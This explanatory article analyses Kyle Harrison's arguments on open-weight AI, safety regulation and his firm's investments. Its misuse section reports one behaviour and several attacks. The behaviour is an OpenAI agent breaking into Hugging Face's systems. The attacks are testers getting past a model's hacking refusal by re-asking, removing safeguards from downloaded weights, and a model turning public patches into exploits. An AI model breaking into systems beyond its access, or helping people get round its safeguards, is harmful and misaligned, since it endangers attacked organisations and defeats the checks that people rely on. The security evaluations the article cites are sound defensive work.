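# Kyle Harrison on open-source AI, safety regulation and defense technology

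## Kyle Harrison, Contrary and the writings

Kyle Harrison is a venture capitalist who writes about technology companies and the politics of artificial intelligence (AI). He is a general partner at the venture firm Contrary, founded its publishing arm, Contrary Research, and writes the weekly newsletter Investing 101. Harrison argues that companies should build AI in the open, because closed development gives a few firms control of a powerful technology. He also argues that the largest AI companies call for safety regulation mainly to protect themselves from competitors, and that the United States needs autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without a human decision for each one, to deter a war with China. He is an investor, not an AI researcher, and Contrary owns shares in several companies that would benefit from the policies he supports.

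### Career and the business of venture capital

Harrison started at the investment firm TCV, then moved to Coatue and later to Index Ventures, according to *Why 75% of Active Investors Will…*, an episode of the venture capital podcast 20VC. At all three he worked mostly on later-stage deals, in which startups that already have a product and customers raise money to grow. His biographies list the data companies Databricks and Snowflake among the investments from those years.

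Contrary's founder, Eric Tarczynski (2022), recalled in *Welcoming Kyle Harrison* that he sent Harrison a cold email within a month of starting the firm. Harrison became an early adviser, and in May 2022 he joined as general partner to help set up a later-stage practice. Until then the San Francisco firm had mainly backed companies at the very beginning. Harrison's own account of the move, Investing 101's *Contrary*, describes a firm organized around people, one that maintains a community of several hundred students, engineers and managers, invests in those who found companies, and points others towards jobs at promising startups.

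Pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, known as limited partners, commit capital to a venture fund for about ten years, and the firm's general partners use it to buy shares in young private companies. The firm commonly takes a yearly fee of around 2% of the fund and keeps around 20% of any profit. If a $100 million fund sells its holdings for $300 million, the firm keeps $40 million of the $200 million profit, leaving fees aside. Contrary's own terms may differ, but the incentive is the same across the industry. The profit arrives only when a larger company buys the startup or its shares begin to trade on a stock exchange, and a few large successes have to pay for many failures. A general partner therefore stands to gain or lose money depending on how the markets of a few companies develop, and a new law or a larger military budget can change those markets substantially.

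Harrison is sometimes critical of the venture capital business. Sourcery's interview with him, *Kyle Harrison, GP at Contrary on Techno Optimism, Talent Vortexes*, lists "Venture Capital Is The Name, AUM Collection Is The Game" among his popular essays. AUM stands for assets under management, the money on which investment firms charge fees.

### The newsletter and the research arm

Investing 101 is the more personal of Harrison's two outlets. Reletter's newsletter directory entry, *Investing 101*, listed 237 issues by the middle of 2026. Most issues are free; paying subscribers also receive an investing journal with news of his portfolio. Sourcery reported more than 17,000 subscribers at the time of its interview. Harrison writes in the first person, often quickly, and takes sides.

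He started Contrary Research in September 2022. It presents itself as a remedy for the lack of information about private companies, which rarely have to publish their accounts. It is free to read and meant for founders, investors, journalists and limited partners. A small staff works with more than a hundred outside contributors, called research fellows, so much of what it publishes is other people's work, and only the texts that Harrison signed are evidence of his views. By April 2026 it had published over 500 company reports and dozens of deep dives, as Harrison (2026) noted in *The Anduril Thesis*, the web page that introduces his book on the weapons maker Anduril.

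A company report profiles a single business. The one on OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is an extreme case. In *The Canonical OpenAI*, Harrison (2025) announced a new version of almost 35,000 words that had taken more than a year. That announcement is a two-minute "perspective", a short comment on the news of the week. A deep dive follows a theme or an industry across many companies and can take an hour to read. A perspective has room for only a claim and a few illustrations, so it would be unfair to expect its arguments to have as much evidence as those in a deep dive.

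### The texts on AI and policy

Harrison's writing on AI and policy is a small part of this output. In order of date, the main texts and some shorter pieces around them are these:

- July 14, 2023. Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues (2023), in *The Openness of AI*, trace OpenAI's retreat from its early promise to share its research and make the case against concentrated control of AI. The reading time is 53 minutes. Harrison had three co-authors: Andriy Mulyar and Brandon Duderstadt, who founded the AI company Nomic, and Alex Liu, a software engineer and Contrary Research fellow.
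- October 9, 2023. A recorded talk, MLOps Community's *The Centralization of Power in AI* (2023), takes up the themes of the deep dive for an audience of machine-learning engineers.
- November 4, 2023. Contrary Research's *From Open Internet to Closed AI* (2023) is a four-minute perspective, by Harrison alone, that compares lobbying over AI with lobbying over the early internet.
- November 18, 2023. Harrison (2023), in *The Weekend OpenAI Almost Broke*, spends two minutes on the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A newsletter essay on the same event, Investing 101's *The Leaders of Movements*, appeared at about the same time.
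- February 15, 2025. Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, takes three minutes to argue that a company's position on AI safety follows from its financial incentives.
- July 17, 2025. Yuan and Harrison (2025), in *AI Progress*, cover the competition between the United States and China in 14 minutes. Colin Yuan is the first author.
- April 29, 2026. *The Anduril Thesis*, a book of 300 pages and more than 100,000 words, sets Anduril against a century of American military and industrial history.

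Harrison also wrote a report with Maxx Yung, "Building an American TSMC", about whether the United States could rebuild its capacity to make advanced chips. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that dominates the production of those chips. The venture firm Lux Capital discussed the report with Harrison in *Intel, chips and America's future*.

The two pieces about Altman's dismissal show how far Harrison's tone depends on the outlet. In the perspective, he advised readers to wait out the speculation and wrote that the cause was still unclear. In the newsletter, he had already settled on a cause, calling the affair "a fundamental debate between effective altruism and effective accelerationism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry that AI could cause human extinction. Effective accelerationists want technology to advance as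 fast as possible. Harrison described both movements, and AI safety, as "crusades", but his sympathies were plain when he wrote that effective altruism had won a battle and not the war. The newsletter therefore shows how Harrison feels about a question better than the perspective does, but it is a less reliable guide to what he could defend at length.

### Open-source, open-weight and closed models

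The argument for openness depends on what a developer makes public. A trained language model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that together determine how it responds to a text. The developer produces them by running training code on an enormous collection of data, and can publish all, some or none of the code, data and weights.

Open-source AI, in the strict sense, is AI whose code, training data and trained model are all public. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, comes close. According to *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, an essay on Armilla's company blog, so few other models do that most of what people call open-source AI is really open-weight AI. Armilla uses the Open Source Initiative's standard, which requires that anyone be able to use, study, modify and share a system. To meet it, a developer has to release the training code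 and enough information about the data for others to study and meaningfully reproduce the system.

An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an example. The owner of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude models, keeps the parameters secret and lets users reach the model only through its own service.

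Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* recounts events in the summer of 2026 that showed the practical difference. In June the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everybody. A few weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then published the full weights. Moonshot can stop offering K3 on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Supporters of open models see this as protection against a company or government cutting users off, while opponents see it as the main danger because nobody can withdraw a model that turns out to be harmful.

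Harrison often uses "open source" for anything people can download. In the 2025 perspective he described Llama, Meta's model family, as "completely open-source", but Armilla counts it among the models whose developers release the weights and disclose relatively little about how they built them. The 2023 deep dive is more careful in places. Harrison and his co-authors noted that Meta had licensed its first LLaMA only for research, and they praised GPT4All because its public code and data let anyone audit how its makers produced it.

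The looseness matters because different benefits need different kinds of openness. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers needs only the weights, but a researcher tracing the source of a model's political bias needs the training data, so an open-weight release may be of little help. In a law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) present a taxonomy in which each component of an AI system has its own spectrum of openness, and opening one component can serve some policy goals while undermining others.

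### Financial interests

Of Contrary's holdings, Nomic is the most closely tied to the argument for open models. Contrary led its seed round, a startup's first substantial outside investment, in 2022. Shortly before the deep dive came out in July 2023, Nomic raised another round from Coatue, Harrison's former employer, and Contrary also took part. So an investor in Nomic and its two founders wrote the deep dive, which argues at length for the kind of AI that Nomic makes.

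The deep dive discloses this, but not completely. At several points an asterisk follows the names of Nomic and Replit, a maker of programming tools, and a footnote explains that Contrary has invested in both. The biographies identify Mulyar and Duderstadt as Nomic's founders. But the passages that praise GPT4All, which Nomic developed, carry neither an asterisk nor Nomic's name. The deep dive also quotes two chief executives at length on the dangers of concentrated power, Amjad Masad of Replit and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Both men had invested their own money in Nomic. Harrison mentioned this, with evident pride, in the newsletter that announced the deep dive, Investing 101's *The Openness of AI*, but someone who read only the deep dive would think the two men were more independent than they were.

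Replit's interest is less direct. *AI is Oil, Not God*, a July 2026 essay in the newsletter Not Boring, explains it with an old rule of technology strategy: a company gains when the things its customers need alongside its product become cheap and plentiful. A business that builds programming tools on language models would rather choose among many inexpensive models than depend on two or three suppliers. The essay also applies the rule to venture firms, since they back companies that use models or compete with the big developers. Contrary is in much the same position.

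The perspectives contain less disclosure. In November 2023 Harrison named Replit among the signatories of a letter asking President Biden to keep AI open and competitive, without mentioning Contrary's stake in the company. The 2025 perspective has only a general legal notice that Contrary's clients may take any position in the companies described. That is easier to excuse, because the piece discusses giants such as Meta and Microsoft and model developers such as OpenAI, none of which is among the known holdings set out here. Still, in that piece Harrison inferred companies' opinions from their financial interests, and a reader who accepts this method can apply it to Contrary. But an investor may also buy shares in an open-model company because he already believes in open models.

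Harrison's biography for the October 2023 talk lists investments by Contrary and by his earlier employers without separating them. The list includes Cohere, which develops its own language models and sells them to businesses, but it does not establish that Contrary owns a share. Contrary publishes a list of its investments, but leaves out those of $50,000 or less and those that a company has not given it permission to name.

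Anduril is the investment most relevant to Harrison's argument about weapons. Contrary first invested in July 2020, almost two years before Harrison arrived, and his current biography lists Anduril among his own investments. He discloses the stake in a footnote to the page that introduces the book and in the opening line of Investing 101's *The Anduril Thesis*. There he also thanks people at Anduril for help with the project, which went through 35 drafts. The book draws on dozens of interviews with the company's founders. Such access is valuable to a historian of the firm, but it also means that the company's own people helped an investor tell its story. In the same newsletter, Harrison mentions a second defense holding, Galadyne, whose liquid propulsion systems could ease a shortage of rocket motors.

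The biography also lists Cursor, an AI programming tool. SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026, according to a headline on Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War* page, so Contrary's stake has presumably become cash or SpaceX shares.

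## The case that open models prevent concentrated power

Harrison's fullest case for openness is "The Openness of AI", the 2023 deep dive he wrote with Alex Liu and the two founders of Nomic, in which Contrary holds a stake. Harrison and colleagues argue that training a model at the largest scale takes more capital than a nonprofit can raise, and the investors who supply it want a return. This gives the company a reason to hide how its models work, since published methods help its rivals. If every leading developer does this, a few companies will control a technology that everybody else depends on. Their control creates single points of failure, hides bias, makes censorship easier and lets them use other people's data without paying. Open models are supposed to prevent this by giving everyone else comparable models.

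### OpenAI as the main example

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders promised to encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. By March 2017 the leadership had concluded that a nonprofit could not pay for enough computing power. In 2018 OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. In its charter that April, it still promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company whose investors could earn at most 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later, half of it as credit for Microsoft's cloud service, and another $10 billion in January 2023.

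Meanwhile, OpenAI published less. In February 2019 it said the full version of GPT-2 was too dangerous to release right away, and it didn't release it until November. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed nothing about the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told an interviewer that competition was the more important reason for the time being, though he expected that to change.

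The sequence fits OpenAI well, but it fits other companies in the deep dive less well. Google already had shareholders in 2017, when its researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. According to Harrison and his co-authors, the change came only in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched, when Google began to hold back papers until it had turned the work into products. The arrival of a serious competitor seems to have mattered more than having investors. Anthropic fits even less well. Its founders left OpenAI, reportedly over the direction it took after Microsoft's investment, and then built a company that the co-authors call "incredibly secretive". They attribute part of the secrecy to a belief in "infohazards", ideas that do harm when they spread. If they are right, a company can withhold its research out of principle as well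 as for profit.

### The harms of control by a few

The plainest of the four harms is the single point of failure. When thousands of organizations send confidential material to one provider, one bug can expose all of it, and the damage grows with the number of users. The deep dive applies the same idea to opinions. Developers refine a model by having people rate its answers, then training it towards the answers those people prefer. If everybody relies on the same model, the preferences of one small group of raters shape the answers everybody gets.

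The complaint about hidden bias came mostly from researchers. Ben Schmidt of Nomic said that without knowing GPT-4's training data, people could not easily tell where it was safe to use. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face said that, as a scientist, she objected to relying on results she could not verify or replicate.

The argument about censorship is more speculative. Harrison and his co-authors start from linguistic relativity, the hypothesis that the structure of a language influences how its speakers think. They infer that the owners of a few widely used models could influence how people think, though they concede that this is probably some way off. The hypothesis is also a poor fit, because it concerns the grammar and vocabulary of whole languages, and a chatbot that avoids certain topics in English changes neither. But the practical worry does not depend on the hypothesis. A company that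 answers questions for hundreds of millions of people can decide what to leave out, and Microsoft, as the deep dive points out, has long experience of bundling new products with ones people already use.

Openness is a weaker remedy for the unpaid use of data, because publishing a dataset shows whose work is in it but doesn't pay them. Artists, programmers and the photo agency Getty had sued AI companies for training on their work without permission, while Reddit and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow wanted payment. The deep dive describes one of the defendants, Stability AI, as perhaps one of the loudest proponents of open source. Atkinson (2025), a former lawyer at Ai2, which made OLMo, argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open releases often make copyright infringement easier and that their makers deserve no exemption from the law.

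### The efficiency evidence of 2023

None of this helps if only the richest companies can build good models. A 2020 OpenAI paper on "scaling laws" found that language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computation. Harrison and his co-authors agreed that scale mattered but argued that other things did too. They thought developers were running short of text, because a model with 100 trillion parameters, the rumored size of GPT-4, would have needed an estimated 180 petabytes of data, and the best datasets held only a few terabytes. Small models, meanwhile, were improving fast.

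Their evidence is now dated. One example was Vicuna-13B, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters that university researchers trained for $300 on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations shared by users. The $300 covered only the last stage of training. Meta had already paid to train LLaMA, the model Vicuna was built on, and OpenAI had paid for the model that produced ChatGPT's half of the conversations.

Harrison and his co-authors also cite a leaked memo by a senior Google engineer, titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. The engineer argued that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good. Jesse Mu, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the tests behind the memo covered a very narrow range of tasks, such as naming a restaurant, and that a fair comparison would use real knowledge work. Harrison and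 his co-authors quote Mu's objection but do not answer it.

Numbers Station, a startup that builds specialized models for businesses, claimed the largest savings. It estimated that running a leading model over a million short rows of data would cost at least $3,700, and said it had matched the quality with a model 800 times smaller and 2,275 times cheaper. If the $3,700 estimate is the baseline for that comparison, the smaller model would cost about $1.60 per million rows. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and Mu's objection applies here too, because a model that does one job cheaply cannot replace a general assistant.

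By 2026 the best open-weight models had gone a long way towards meeting Mu's standard. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. But both models are large, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as Vicuna. Its makers caught up by using scale, which counts against the claim that open developers could do without it. Small models have also kept improving. The research group Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year (*Open-weight models*).

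### Four barriers

The deep dive ends by calling for the removal of four barriers. To remove the information barrier, developers would publish their data, their code and tools for examining the data, and models would run offline so that sensitive material never left the user's machine. To remove the ideological barrier, the deep dive proposes a democratic process for deciding what a model can say. It calls for both a "universal compromise" on these limits and different models for different constituencies, which are hard to reconcile. Downloadable weights favor the second approach, because each group can adjust its own copy without a vote.

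Removing the technological barrier means making models that run locally on cheap, low-powered machines, as Nomic's GPT4All did with 4 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor. Removing the geographical barrier means making models that can spread to people everywhere, even those without internet access. The strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, are far from meeting these last two goals. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, 350 times the memory GPT4All needed. A model that size is within reach of a university or company but too large for a villager's old laptop.

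### How far open-weight models trail

The argument requires open models to be good enough that nobody has to accept the leaders' terms, but not to be the best. Epoch AI measured how far open models trail the leaders, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six when they required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the earlier leader's. They had found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

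Epoch's researchers think their method may understate the gap. Open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. The leading closed companies also do not always release their strongest models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026 and roughly matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

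A single figure also hides differences between skills, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. Hacking is the most closely studied skill. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. By October, Epoch AI estimated six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model. TechInformed reported that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Later steps are harder, so the gap in ability is larger than the gap in step counts.

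Open-weight models are much cheaper, however. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that tasks both models solved every time cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. On the same basis, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 28 cents. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. Even so, this is better evidence for the efficiency claim than anything in the deep dive, because a government institute compared the models on demanding work.

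Developers of open models may still depend on closed ones. According to The Decoder, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's technology, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Vicuna's makers had openly done the same with ChatGPT. If the accusation is true, open-weight models can limit the power of the leading companies but would have trouble replacing them, because someone has to build the stronger model first. Lambert expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up".

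### Who makes the open models

In 2023 Harrison and his co-authors expected the counterweight to concentrated power to come from a "long tail" of small organizations and individuals. In July 2026 the British industry body OpenUK found instead that companies build most of the leading open models and share them as finished products. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, lead in open models. Individuals and volunteer communities write much of the software that turns models into agents, so the long tail is active, but it depends on the models a few large companies choose to release.

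Those companies can change their minds. The deep dive presented Meta as a champion of open source, but Epoch AI's data lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba built its reputation on open weights, but its Qwen 3.6 Plus is also listed as available only through the company's service. OpenAI moved in the other direction in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. OpenUK also reports that China's latest five-year plan puts more emphasis on making money from AI. This supports the deep dive's claim that the need for returns pushes companies towards secrecy, but it also means that the supply of open models is less secure than the remedy requires. Nobody can withdraw the weights already released, but at the present pace of progress they will soon be out of date.

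The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report that puts open models at 20% of usage, measured by text processed, but only 4% of revenue. This is good for users, who get a fifth of their AI at a very low price, but less encouraging for the distribution of power, because most of the money for the next generation of models still goes to closed companies. Atkinson concludes that open-source AI has not disrupted the oligopoly, and Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, warn that technology giants can use openness to entrench themselves. Both arguments go too far if they mean that openness makes no difference, because a customer who can switch to an open model four or six months behind has a bargaining position that nobody would have if every model were closed.

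China's lead also complicates the argument about censorship. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese developer's model can carry that government's limits on speech into copies all over the world. People who have the weights can retrain their copy to remove those limits, which customers of a closed model cannot do, but most will probably use the model without changing it.

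### Weights without training data

There is good evidence that downloadable weights help researchers. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned open models and found 258 that needed access to the weights. It compared these with 137 papers that used closed models, and sorted the work into eight kinds. Five required the weights, including compressing a model, combining several models and continuing a model's training on new material. Fine-tuning a model for a particular task and examining its internal workings mostly required them too. Only prompting, or asking a model questions and studying its answers, worked equally well with closed models, and researchers did little else with them.

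The study shows what access to model weights makes possible, but not how much knowledge resulted. Most of the models it covered had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough for one graphics processor or a small cluster. Few academic groups could do the same work on Kimi K3, which is much larger.

Open weights make a model only partly transparent. A researcher who has them can keep one version of the model indefinitely, repeat experiments on it and look for the internal features behind a biased answer, but cannot trace the bias to its source without the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for full openness, says that without data and code users may be unable to fully audit, adapt or secure a system. It adds that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, so the undisclosed choices of a few developers spread widely. Schmidt's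 complaint about GPT-4 also applies to Kimi K3, since Moonshot has not published its training data either. Writers and artists whose work was used to train an open-weight model are no better able to claim payment than those whose work was used to train a closed one. Of the harms in the deep dive, open weights do the most to reduce dependence on a single supplier, while addressing hidden bias and unpaid data calls for publishing the data and code too, which few developers do.

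### Misuse and the defenders' reply

The same freedom to retrain a model that lets users remove a government's censorship also lets criminals remove the developer's safeguards. A company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model. AISI notes that the company permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The remaining protection is mainly the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can often undo easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without undoing this training, by asking again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, and that it blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than comparable American models.

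The deep dive hardly deals with this danger. It mentions the spread of models among bad actors, but answers that closed systems give such people opportunities too, and that openness makes "good players of all sizes" more capable. It praises the volunteer group EleutherAI for its open models, including GPT-J. Nobel and colleagues recount that criminals later built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and fraudulent emails, on GPT-J.

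*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on November 24 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen this rise since September. Attackers were combining software that security professionals had designed to test their own defenses with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to closed models. The NCSC said that this made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

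This is serious evidence against unrestricted release, but the NCSC named two sources of models and did not say how many attacks came from each, so it is unclear how much open weights contributed. If open-weight models disappeared, some attackers would turn to the illegal resellers, where they would presumably pay more and risk the developer cutting them off.

Supporters of openness reply that defenders need capable models too, and can run open ones privately and adapt them. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article also mentions Antares, Cisco's family of open-weight models for finding flaws in code. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop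 millions.

AI also seems to be helping people repair software on a large scale. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that AI allows people to find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. Developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But Horne was talking about AI in general, and closed models are better at hacking, so much of this progress may be due to them. The Hugging Face case is more direct evidence for open weights, though it is only one incident.

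A short lag between open and closed models keeps the leading companies' power in check, but it also gives defenders less time to use the strongest closed models before attackers can download something similar. AISI treats this period as time to prepare.

Speed is the defenders' main difficulty. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. An experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026 supports the point. Firefox is open-source software, so its developers' repairs can become public before users can install them. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 such repairs for six releases, and it used them to develop working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

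## The case that safety regulation protects large AI companies

In two short perspectives, from November 2023 and February 2025, Harrison argues that the largest AI companies call for safety regulation because it would hold back their competitors. He is accusing them of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Governments that propose AI rules usually cite dangers such as misuse.

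### The incentive argument

The argument is that safety rules burden small companies more than large ones. Complying takes lawyers, testers and paperwork, and much of the expense is the same whatever the size of the firm. Harrison infers that large companies that ask for such rules want protection from smaller competitors. He gives no figures, but suppose a rule costs every developer $1 million a year. A startup with $2 million in revenue would spend half of it on compliance, while a company with $10 billion would spend 0.01% and might accept that expense if the rule drove the startup out of business.

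In the 2023 perspective for Contrary Research, Harrison applied the argument to President Biden's executive order on AI and the AI Safety Summit in Britain, which came in the same week. He relayed startups' complaint that the new requirements would limit smaller firms, and accused the established companies of "pulling up the ladder behind themselves". He also quoted the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who wrote that if regulation locks in incumbents, it is notable that the early winners in AI seem the most eager to alarm Washington, yet do not seem alarmed enough to stop their own work.

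Harrison built the 2025 perspective around a speech that Vice President JD Vance had just given at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Vance said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the people or the incumbent. Harrison went further, writing that AI safety had become the "default rallying cry" for what felt to him like attempted regulatory capture.

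### What each company stands to gain

Harrison's evidence is that each company's position matches how it makes money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had put billions into Anthropic and OpenAI, and he argued that control over closed models helps them sell more cloud computing. Meta had no cloud service to sell and wanted better models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, so it could afford to give Llama away. Harrison and colleagues reported that Mark Zuckerberg had told investors much the same in 2023, saying that Meta gains when the industry standardizes on its tools because it can use other people's improvements.

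The explanation fits cloud companies less well. People who download a free model still have to run it, and many rent machines to do so. The investor John Luttig makes this point in an attack on open-source AI that Harrison quotes in Investing 101's *The Tail That Wags The Dog*. Amazon and Microsoft both offered Llama to their cloud customers well before 2025, so they could earn money from open models too. Their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI give them a clearer reason to prefer closed models.

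Harrison's other example is DeepSeek. In January 2025 the Chinese company released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at reasoning, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Sam Altman then told Reddit users that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing course was not the highest priority. Harrison called this a "shocking admission" and concluded that companies under pressure abandon their values and follow their incentives. But a competitor's success can also change a sincere opinion, because keeping a model secret prevents much less misuse once a similarly strong one is freely available.

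OpenAI's next move fits the incentive account quite well. It released gpt-oss but kept its strongest models closed, as one would expect if free competition had reduced the value of secrecy only for weaker models. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed is harder to explain, because the company still made its money mainly from advertising. Zuckerberg had written in the summer of 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced, and gave safety as a reason. It is plausible that Meta had spent so much on AI that it now wanted to sell access. But if the same advertising business can explain both openness and secrecy, the incentive account did not predict either.

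Harrison gives more weight to character in his newsletter, Investing 101. In *Founder Ideology*, a 2025 essay that sorts founders by what drives them, he describes Altman as a "professional founder", someone who buys into a vision that others had first, and thinks that both Altman and Zuckerberg have drifted towards being hucksters. Another 2025 essay, which he excerpts in *Having a Conversation With Myself* (2025), argues that firm beliefs "can supersede incentives". If so, some of the people who ask for safety rules may be sincere, a possibility that the 2025 perspective gives little weight.

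### The comparison with the early internet

In his 2023 perspective, Harrison compared AI with the internet of the 1990s, which grew from 2 million users to 414 million in a decade. Internet providers lobbied to become its toll booths, Disney and Time Warner wanted stricter copyright, and AOL wanted rules that suited its closed service. "But, by and large, they failed," he wrote. He saw a "near-perfect parallel" with AI, except that this time the establishment was winning.

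The copyright lobby did well in the 1990s. In October 1998 Congress passed the Copyright Term Extension Act, which Disney had lobbied for and which added 20 years to copyright terms, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which made it illegal to break the digital locks on copyrighted works. The second law was a compromise, since it also shielded websites from liability for infringing material their users posted if they took it down on request. Mass protests did not come until January 2012, when Wikipedia and thousands of other sites went dark to oppose the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), and Congress shelved the bill.

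Net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, has an even less settled history. The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules in 2010, and a court struck down most of them in 2014. The commission passed stronger rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, but an appeals court struck them down in January 2025. When Harrison presented net neutrality as a victory in November 2023, no federal rule was in force, though California and some other states had their own. AOL is his best example, because its users did leave for the open web.

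Net neutrality is also an awkward example for an argument against regulation, because it is itself a regulation that restrained large companies for the benefit of small ones. But the comparison may understate Harrison's worry. The studios and telephone companies were defending older businesses against the internet, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell the new technology themselves, so they would benefit from rules that let AI grow while keeping newcomers out.

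### Who supported and opposed the rules

Biden's order required developers to report any training run that used more than 10^26 calculations, along with the results of their safety tests. A leading chip of the time, sustaining 400 trillion calculations a second, would need about 70 million hours for such a run, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. The startup with $2 million in revenue could not have afforded a run near that size. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, and a small company could have crossed it for about $140,000 by the same estimate. But developers only had to report these runs, not get permission for them, and the government's study of open-weight models under the order recommended monitoring them without immediate restrictions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than four weeks before Harrison's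 second perspective.

California's bill SB 1047 is a more direct test, because Harrison wrote in Investing 101 that it felt "draconian, unnecessary, and as if it was written by OpenAI". State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, with support from AI safety groups, and OpenAI came out against it in August 2024. Google, Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his own company, xAI. Harrison also called the bill a law, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

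Anthropic's part in SB 1047 gives the capture argument more support, because a large developer helped write the terms of its own regulation. The company asked for changes, Wiener accepted many of them, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. However, the final bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

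Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers that pass the 10^26 threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million compliance bill would cost such a company at most 0.2% of its revenue, and a small startup would not have to pay it. Anthropic endorsed the law. Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it, and OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies meet state requirements by following federal or European arrangements.

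The companies have also funded opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. That summer a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group with over $100 million to spend against strict regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

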